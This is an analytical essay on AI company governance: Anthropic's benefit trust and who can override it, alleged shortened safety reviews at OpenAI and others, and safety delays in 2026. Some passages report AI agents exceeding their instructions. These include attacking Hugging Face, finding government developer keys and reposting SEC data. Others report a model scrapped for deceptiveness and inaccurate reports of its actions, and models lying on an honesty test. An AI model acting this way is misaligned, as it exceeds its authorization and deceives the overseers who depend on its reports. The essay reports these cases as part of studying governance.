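Replacing directors is the trust's most powerful option and its slowest. The trustees would have to learn of the danger, agree that the board was handling it badly, and find new directors. The new board could then halt the launch or dismiss the chief executive, but management might need only an afternoon to put the model on sale. The new directors could still withdraw it, because Anthropic's customers use its models through online services and do not receive the weights. They could not undo an attack already carried out with the model.

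The trust also cannot tell the directors it elects how to vote, because they must use their own judgment. One of them might read the same test results as the trustees and approve a launch that the trustees oppose.

Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members have experience overseeing large organizations, but they would probably need outside help to challenge Anthropic's researchers on a technical point.

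The trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors by majority vote, so a trustee who annoys investors needs only the other trustees' support to stay. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders had helped to select the first trustees, which could either preserve the mission or make the trust less independent of the people it oversees.

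### What Anthropic told investors about delaying models

The founders' letter in the prospectus warns investors that safety may cost them money. According to Vonk, Anthropic keeps the option of moving more slowly if that makes its systems safer, even at a competitive disadvantage. The letter's example is a model that Anthropic at first held back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. The first risk listed in the prospectus is that Anthropic's models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again.

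These warnings protect a board that delays a release, because an investor who bought shares after reading them would struggle to convince a court that Anthropic had concealed the possibility of a delay. But the letter describes delay only as an option, so the warnings give investors who want more caution very little to enforce.

Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also notes that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. An investor who wanted a faster launch could quote that passage to the board. Mowshowitz concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The delay the company announced a month later suggests it was somewhat more willing to act alone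 than he had inferred.

### Who can end the trust

Anthropic originally allowed a large enough shareholder majority to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe, because the trust was an experiment that might go wrong. AI Lab Watch, a website that monitored AI companies' safety practices, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked.

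The required majority has changed. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives a threshold of 75% of the voting power until November 2025, not counting non-voting preferred shares or the trust's own stock. An alternative route required majorities of the founders' and preferred shares. Reports before the listing gave a later threshold of 85%. A rise would fit Anthropic's original plan to make the trust harder to override as it gained the right to elect more directors.

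Under an 85% rule, shareholders with just over 15% of the votes could have blocked the trust's removal. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares would not have counted toward the threshold. But if enough other investors and employees had wanted to remove the trust, they could have done so without proving wrongdoing by the trustees.

Loops found no investor override in the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. That charter required the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several other classes, to convert the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock. Loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. The trust is also protected because shareholders cannot amend the charter without the board, and the trust elects most of the board.

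The listing gave the founders a central role in any override. Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This fits Popular AI's description of the employees' Class E shares, which vote on specified protections. Stokel-Walker found that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties.

Outside investors therefore cannot end the trust without the founders. Even if the 85% threshold still applies and counts the founders' 50.1%, investors holding all the other general votes would have only 49.9%. To reach 85%, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. If the employees' vote has replaced that threshold, the founders may not need any outside investors.

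The founders lose their extra votes if fewer than three of the seven remain at Anthropic for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three of Anthropic's directors, while the trust, whose share does not expire, would still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. Investors could threaten the trust more if they also inherited the founders' role in overruling it.

### Fried and Reiter's argument for an override

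Fried and Reiter (2026) defend the failsafe, which they call a "kill switch", in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. It looks like a weakness to people who want the trust to resist investors. The paper came out in May, before Anthropic's registration statement became public.

Fried and Reiter begin with a conflict built into OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company takes money from investors who want a return, but lets people those investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up. They know of only one earlier case with such a sharp conflict, though many companies, such as Bosch and Novo Nordisk, have unusual owners. Bosch has no outside investors who could object. Novo Nordisk does, but their aims largely match those of the foundation that controls it.

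The next premise is that nobody can give such guardians good incentives. Shareholders can dismiss ordinary directors and tie their pay to the share price. Benefit to humanity has no comparable measure, and the guardians, whom Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals", do not answer to the people they are supposed to represent.

Most critics expect such guardians to do too little. Roberto Tallarita, a law scholar, wrote in 2023 that OpenAI needed so much cash that even creative structures would "struggle to tame the profit motive". Gad Weiss argues that investors who pay in stages can use the next payment to make a start-up neglect safety. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir think directors appointed to protect the public interest usually have only symbolic influence, because they lack shareholders' support.

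Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but they also warn of the opposite danger, that guardians who can't be dismissed and have no clear test of success may do too much. Such guardians may harm investors and also set back their own mission. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble". Investors can limit the damage if a large majority of shareholders can remove the guardians. Fried and Reiter conclude that this override makes the company safer to invest in, but concede that it also makes the guardians less able to protect society.

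#### The Ben & Jerry's case

Ben & Jerry's is an American ice-cream maker known for its progressive politics. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed on a board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the "social mission" and the integrity of the brand. Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private.

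In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. The independent directors opposed sales in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Israeli law did not let the licensee refuse to sell there while still selling elsewhere in the country, so the directors could end those sales only by leaving Israel altogether.

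More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million in Unilever shares. Unilever, then worth about $150 billion, quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value. It also faced lawsuits in Israel and the United States.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territory for as long as he wished, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. The directors, who had tried to end the sales, could no longer stop them.

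They sued Unilever and settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to pay Ben & Jerry's $5 million in two instalments, which Ben & Jerry's would distribute, and to buy ingredients from a Palestinian almond collective. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Late that year Magnum declared that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria to serve (CFO Brew, 2026). She lost her seat when Ben & Jerry's introduced term limits for directors. Ben Cohen, a co-founder, accused Magnum of "actually destroying" the social mission.

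#### What the case supports

The case shows that guardians can defeat their own purpose, but it is weaker evidence of how much they cost investors. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time as the announcement, and the news article that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall in its shares attributed it to rising commodity prices. The boycott may therefore have caused only a small part of the $10 billion loss. Fried may also not be a neutral observer, because he was an expert witness in a related arbitration, which is confidential, though the paper's account of the main events comes from public records.

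An override would also probably have made little difference to Unilever, which won without one because it controlled the business assets and could transfer them to someone who would keep selling. The directors had a right to object but did not control what they wanted to protect. An AI company's guardians would be in a similar position if a cloud partner held a usable copy of a model and a licence to sell it. For people who want guardians to be effective, the case supports giving guardians control of the weights at least as strongly as it supports letting investors dismiss them.

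Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI in November 2023, where investors also had no formal right to remove the directors. At both companies, investors prevailed within a year without an override. An override might have made their recovery quicker and cheaper, but these two cases do not show that they needed one.

Fried and Reiter's concern still applies to safety stops. If Anthropic's directors withheld a model for a year because of a danger that turned out to be imaginary, a less careful competitor could take its customers. That would hurt investors, and it would also hurt the mission, because Anthropic would have less money for safety research and less influence over the industry. Fried and Reiter also argue that guardians at one or two companies achieve little for society, because companies without guardians will take the profitable opportunities that the others give up.

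#### When shareholders would use an override

An override may remove the trust's protection when it is most needed. Shareholders would not organize an 85% vote over a two-week delay, but they would have a much stronger reason to if the board withheld the company's most valuable model for a year and the share price halved. The abilities that make a model valuable can also make it dangerous, so the costliest safety stops may also be the most important. Even if no one ever calls a vote, trustees who expect shareholders to remove them might choose cautious directors for small decisions and compliant ones for large decisions.

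A high threshold reduces this danger. Many shareholders would also lose money if a model caused a disaster, and clear evidence of danger would probably persuade more than 15% of them to oppose an override. The trust would be most exposed to an override when the evidence was uncertain, which is common in safety testing. An override might then remove reasonably careful trustees as well as reckless ones.

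The disagreement is partly about whom the structure should protect. Fried and Reiter mainly assess the risk to investors and take no position on whether OpenAI's protected guardians are good for society. Their whole argument could lead an investor to buy shares only in companies with an override, but a regulator who accepted it could still prefer guardians whom investors cannot remove if it thought a catastrophe was worse than an occasional unnecessary delay.

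Tallarita's criticism suggests that removing the override would do little to strengthen the guardians if the company's need for cash already makes them give way. He and Lucian Bebchuk have also argued that directors put shareholders first because investors appoint them and companies often tie their pay to the share price. Outside investors appoint none of Anthropic's directors, which weakens the first incentive, but the need to raise more money still creates pressure.

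### The override after the listing

Fried and Reiter called Anthropic's trust "partly insulated" because a large majority of shareholders could remove it. That description no longer fits well, because investors, whom they define as people who buy shares mainly for financial returns, now need the founders' agreement to do so. For outside investors, Anthropic has moved closer to OpenAI and the original Ben & Jerry's.

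By Fried and Reiter's reasoning, this should have made the shares less attractive, but investors paid $83 a share, above Anthropic's proposed range of $70 to $78. They may have cared more about the company's growth than its governance. They were also used to founders with extra votes, since 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, according to Lichtenberg. The sale weakens the claim that such structures scare investors away, but it does not show that investors would have accepted the trust without the founders' extra votes.

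The founders can do some of what Fried and Reiter wanted from an investor override. They know the business and own a lot of stock, so they have good reason to act against trustees who seem likely to ruin the company. The trust can also restrain the founders, because its directors can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. But if the trust and the founders both supported an unnecessary delay, ordinary investors could do little except complain or sell.

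Employees may decide a conflict between the trust and the founders. A note in the Harvard Law Review describes workers paid in shares as "superstakeholders" who are likely to care more about profit than about the mission. Many of OpenAI's staff had shares to sell when they demanded Altman's return in 2023. If Anthropic's employees feared that a long safety stop would greatly reduce the value of their stock, they might help the founders overrule the trust. But those who worked on the model might know better than anyone why it was dangerous.

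A funder who wanted to force a release at Anthropic would need insiders on its side. With the support of four founders and enough employees, it could override the trust if the trust's directors refused to launch. But the founders include the chief executive, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check. The old override threatened the trust because investors might use it to force a release, and the new one gives much of that power to managers who may want the same release.

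## Documented cases of skipped or shortened safety review

A funder who wants an early launch doesn't need to outvote a trust or a safety committee if nobody completes the review. Between 2022 and 2026, insiders and outside critics alleged five cases in which OpenAI or Microsoft, its partner and largest investor, skipped a safety review, shortened it, or went ahead without the safeguards it called for. In the earliest case, Microsoft gave users a model that the reviewers had not approved. In the other four, the evidence points to OpenAI's own leaders and to competition from other developers. There is no public evidence that a funder demanded any of those releases.

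### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had agreed that a model reaching certain levels of capability needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed this way.

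In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India through its search engine, Bing, without their knowledge and without waiting for the joint board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes the fullest account, a New Yorker investigation from April 2026 based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4 but later confirmed that it had.

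OpenAI's directors learned of "the breach" in India by chance, when an employee pulled Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting and asked if she knew about it, according to a New Yorker account quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

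Microsoft took one of the five routes to an unapproved release, the one open to a partner that already has a copy of the model. This counts as forcing a release only if Microsoft's licence at the time allowed it to test unreleased models on its own customers without the joint board's approval. If the licence, which is not public, did not allow this, Microsoft broke its contract.

Microsoft also overrode OpenAI's advice on a larger launch, that of the Bing chatbot in February 2023. OpenAI had warned it about the risks of adding a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. A warning is not a safety stop, so this was not necessarily an unapproved release. But in both cases the funder wanted to move faster than the developer. Microsoft was trying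 to win search users from Google, so its motive probably had more to do with its own business than with the value of its OpenAI stake. An investor with no product to launch would have had less reason to hurry and no copy of the model to release.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, allegedly tried to avoid taking GPT-4 Turbo to the joint board. OpenAI announced the model, a cheaper version of GPT-4, that November. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No." The jury in *Musk v. Altman* saw the recording in May 2026.

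TechYes (2026) reports that Murati had checked Altman's claim with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. Her testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous leak because she gave it under oath and had asked the lawyer concerned, but it is still one person's account of a private conversation. She also described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", so she was not accusing him of putting investors ahead of safety.

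It was not obvious whether the cheaper version of GPT-4 needed its own review. The joint board had already reviewed GPT-4, and a lawyer might honestly have concluded that the cheaper version did not reach a new level of capability. Murati objected that the lawyers had not reached that conclusion. If she had believed Altman, OpenAI could have skipped the review without anyone deciding that it was unnecessary.

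In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Such incidents help explain why the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 said they could not trust his reports.

Microsoft probably did not apply the pressure in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. Its staff sat on the joint board, so bypassing the board would have excluded Microsoft, OpenAI's largest funder, from the decision. Microsoft's product teams may have wanted the model sooner than its safety reviewers did, but Murati's reported testimony covers only what Altman told her.

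### A week of testing for GPT-4o

OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was the first major model to go through the new process. OpenAI had to test the model for catastrophic risks and rate each one. It had promised not to release the model if any risk was rated above "Medium" until safeguards lowered the rating to "Medium" or below.

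OpenAI's leaders had already set a May launch date for GPT-4 Omni when the safety team was testing it. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the team felt pressure to finish the tests in time. The testers had one week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarizes the Post's report.

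A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that the schedule had been "squeezed" and that the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", according to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied cutting corners, Windows Central reported. It also said that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model.

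These accounts are consistent because the framework set no minimum number of days, so OpenAI could run every required test in a week and comply. The employees who complained mostly expected GPT-4o to pass, according to the version of the Post's report in the Sun Journal. OpenAI later rated the model Medium overall, which its rule allowed. The greater concern is that the company fixed the launch date and sent the invitations before anyone knew the results. A tester who found something alarming on the sixth day would have had to ask leadership to cancel a launch it had already planned.

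Later lawsuits make a more serious accusation. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026) alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" because of competition from other AI companies and squeezed months of testing into a week. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and Altman, claiming that they ignored internal and external safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). These are only allegations, and the passage about testing in the Lines complaint repeats much of what the Post's sources had already told the newspaper, so it does not count as independent confirmation unless new documents or testimony support it.

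More review time might not have uncovered the danger at issue in the Lines case. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o kept a man in a mental health crisis attached to the chatbot. The 2023 framework covered threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons but had no category for emotional dependence.

If competition did set the date, the rival was probably Google, which opened its annual developer conference the day after OpenAI's launch. In the passages about testing, neither the Post's sources nor Lines's lawyers accuse an investor of asking for the May date.

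### Reports of shorter testing in 2025

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release, but some had less than a week for o3, a model built to work through problems step by step. OpenAI planned to release o3 the following week. TechBriefly (2025) repeats one tester's description of the change as "a recipe for disaster". Some researchers also complained that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

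GPT-4's testers found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months. At the same pace, a one-week test would have missed them. Testers may have needed less time by 2025, because they knew better what to look for and could automate more of the work. OpenAI gave automation as a reason for the shorter schedule. But automated tests mainly check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the GPT-4 testers had discovered new ones.

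The reports are good evidence that testing schedules got shorter, but not that anyone broke a commitment, because no published rule required a fixed testing period. They rely on anonymous testers, who knew how many days they had but had only indirect knowledge of why.

Press reports attributed OpenAI's rush to release o3 to competition. City AM named Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals, and TechBriefly added the Chinese company DeepSeek. A few days later, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also had a funding deadline at the time, but SoftBank's condition for the funding concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, not o3.

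### GPT-5.3-Codex and California law

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its own published safety framework. OpenAI had not yet published its separate framework for SB 53, so the accusation was based on the Preparedness Framework.

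The dispute is about one type of safeguard, and the testing was not hurried. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports 3,526 hours of attempts by outside experts to get around the company's safeguards. Those experts worked with earlier models, though British and American government testers had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex itself.

OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first it had treated this way. Under the Preparedness Framework, that rating triggers protections against misuse by customers. It also appears to trigger protections against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, in case the model deceives its developers or sabotages their work. OpenAI was monitoring the model's internal use only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for the report on internal safeguards that its framework describes.

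OpenAI said it did not need those safeguards yet. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the requirement was meant only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan (*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026) that the model had shown no such ability, and that the Safety Advisory Group's judgment supported this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

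OpenAI's two judgments are hard to reconcile. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out dangerous abilities. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy either, yet it treated that ability as absent. US government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis, which is a reason not to assume that it couldn't work alone, though not proof that it could.

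Even if the Midas Project is right, GPT-5.3-Codex is a poor example of an override. OpenAI says the model completed its full governance process, and the advisory group supported the crucial finding. No one with authority to block the release had done so. The disputed safeguards also mainly protect against what the model might do inside OpenAI, so the company could have sold access to customers while restricting its own staff's use. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

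The dispute grew in July, after OpenAI's agents, which had reportedly operated on their own for days, attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asking "where are the safeguards now". The attack involved later models, so it is not evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do, but it shows how quickly OpenAI's reason for leaving out the safeguards could stop applying.

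In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations. By then OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in OpenAI's safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra. This allegation is easier to check than February's because it does not depend on interpreting an ambiguous sentence. OpenAI could have assigned the tiers without publishing them, and it told Fortune it was confident it complied with the law.

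Neither the Midas Project nor OpenAI mentioned a funder. Nolan described GPT-5.3-Codex as part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding, which again suggests that OpenAI moved fast because of competition. No reported message or testimony shows how competition affected the decision about safeguards.

### Google, xAI and a partner that slowed down

The Midas Project has made similar allegations against other developers. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes an update to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on 12 February 2026. The updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations for any update that materially improved performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that Google had carried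 out further evaluations and found it safe. A week later Google published a safety report for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher suspects had been running Deep Think all along. Google may therefore have completed its review but published it late.

In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time.

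Outside investors had little part to play at either company, because the people who decided on the launch also controlled the money.

A partner with its own copy of a model can make its own decision about release, and it may be more cautious than the developer. Microsoft was more cautious with another xAI model, Grok 4, which xAI had already released when Microsoft considered selling access to it on Azure in August 2025. Microsoft's testers reported "ugly" safety findings, and the company limited the model to a private trial with selected customers, according to Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*. Earlier that year, however, Satya Nadella had hurried DeepSeek's R1 model onto the same service.

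### Who pressed for speed

| Case | Strongest evidence about who wanted speed | Route taken by a funder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Microsoft, a partner that also invests | Partner's copy |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Altman, according to Murati | None known |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI's leaders, who set the date; competition, according to a lawsuit | None known |
| o3, 2025 | Competition, according to testers | None known |
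| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Competition in coding, from the context only | None known |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, 2026 | No direct evidence | None needed, since Google funds the model |
| Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | No direct evidence | None needed, since Musk controlled xAI |

The published evidence on these cases contains no record of direct orders or informal pressure from investors, payments that depended on the launch date, or the removal of anyone who was holding a model back. Company leaders could shorten or avoid a review themselves because they set the schedule and decided which rules applied.

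However, competition and investor pressure are hard to separate. A chief executive who cuts testing to beat Google may fear losing customers or disappointing investors at the next funding round. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would drop safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and computing suppliers would not tolerate policies that reduced their returns, so even a developer that cared about safety would have to maximize profit to keep its funding.

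Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding of danger could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors kept building. He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. His account fits Hermle and Leicht's prediction, but ordinary competition could explain the pressure just as well, since a company with no outside investors would also fear losing customers.

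### Why the lack of evidence proves little

The people who leaked details of these cases were mostly testers and safety researchers. They knew how many days they had and what they had left unfinished, but they were not present when investors spoke to the chief executive. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI staff asked AI companies to exempt them from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public about risks, which suggests that some had kept quiet about what they knew.

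The available evidence also excludes secret contract terms, including Microsoft's licence and the event that would oblige Amazon to pay OpenAI its remaining $35 billion. A term that rewarded an early launch could affect a decision without anyone mentioning it in an email. Private conversations usually become public only when someone sues. *Musk v. Altman* made Nadella's messages about OpenAI's board public, but Musk's lawyers did not need to reconstruct each launch.

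How much silence proves depends on how likely the evidence was to come out. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% estimate that an investor privately pressed for a particular launch, and that such pressure becomes public in one case out of five. If nothing has emerged, the estimate should fall only to about 26%:

0.30 × 0.80 ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 0.26

A court order to release a model would be much harder to hide than a phone call from an investor. If the public would learn of such an order nine times out of ten, finding no report of one would lower a 30% estimate that it had happened to about 4%. These figures are invented, but they show why the public record is fairly good evidence that no court has forced a release and poor evidence that no investor has privately pressed for one.

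A lawsuit by California could eventually produce better records. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI and its foundation over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The state objects that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). If a judge orders OpenAI to hand over more, the state could look for messages from investors about the pace of development. But the suit concerns how OpenAI tested experimental models, so OpenAI could argue that its investors' views on launch dates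 are irrelevant.

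## Safety delays in 2026 and how investors responded

OpenAI and Anthropic also announced six delays on safety grounds between August and November 2026. Three delayed training, and three delayed public release. Investors have more reason to oppose a release delay, because a finished model could start earning money at once, while a model in training may be months from sale.

| Delay | What the company held back | Length |
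|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Training | Two weeks, or longer for the largest runs |
| OpenAI's Astra | Release and some development | About a month from the announcement |
| OpenAI, late September | Training | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Permanent, but a successor came out in November |
| Anthropic's next model | Training | At least six weeks |
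| Anthropic's new frontier models | General release | Until Anthropic improves its misuse filters |

### OpenAI's pauses in training

The first pause began in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release, while it isolated its research systems and expanded its monitoring. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, once it had new security requirements in place.

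Sam Altman publicly defended the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes him as writing that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares, and Anthropic had argued days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so OpenAI risked losing ground to its closest rival. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the pause.

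The pause delayed research more than sales. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring raised the computing cost of the model activity it covered by about 20%. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the attack. OpenAI's net cash outflow in 2026 amounts to $15 million about every three hours, but that estimate excludes the cost of the delayed research.

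On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. In one case they found developer keys that gave access to Department of Education data, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI halted training of its latest models within hours. The company gave no date for restarting and expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

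### The models OpenAI withheld

OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have Critical abilities in computer security, and announced that it would slow the model's release. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra in early September. It had not announced a planned launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

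The delay does not seem to have driven customers away. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had strained its computing capacity.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorized tasks and whether it reported its actions accurately. Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that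 the model went ahead without checking back for further directions.

It is unclear who made the final decision to delay the model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) traces the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Either Altman or the safety committee, which had requested two earlier delays, could have ordered it, but the press accounts do not mention the committee.

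The commercial cost of the cancellation was probably modest. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. OpenAI had new products to sell, and a few weeks earlier it had lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted them. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited less than two months beyond the planned date for an improved model.

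In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the cancellation but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Under a voluntary process, a company can decide not to cancel its next launch, and a funder might influence that decision.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

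Anthropic delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Dario Amodei announced the delay in an essay and warned that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He explained that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He added that no incident had prompted the decision.

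Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. This pause could cost the company revenue sooner than the training delay would, because it affects models that are ready for sale. Anthropic can still sell the models it has already released.

Amodei presented both measures as the company's own choice, and the press accounts do not mention a vote by the board or the trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Investors were therefore hearing about a slower schedule from a chief executive who still intended to build more powerful models.

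Anthropic could easily afford to wait. It had raised $81 billion in its listing eleven days earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The research organization METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

Anthropic was also under pressure to slow down. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, Nolan reports, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. This may cost more than the six weeks, because the first group moved indefinitely.

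### Why Anthropic's share price is weak evidence

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that the company's market value increased by $190 billion to $1.42 trillion. Amazon's 14.6% stake gained about $28 billion on paper and Google's 13.4% stake about $25 billion, so neither had an immediate financial reason to complain.

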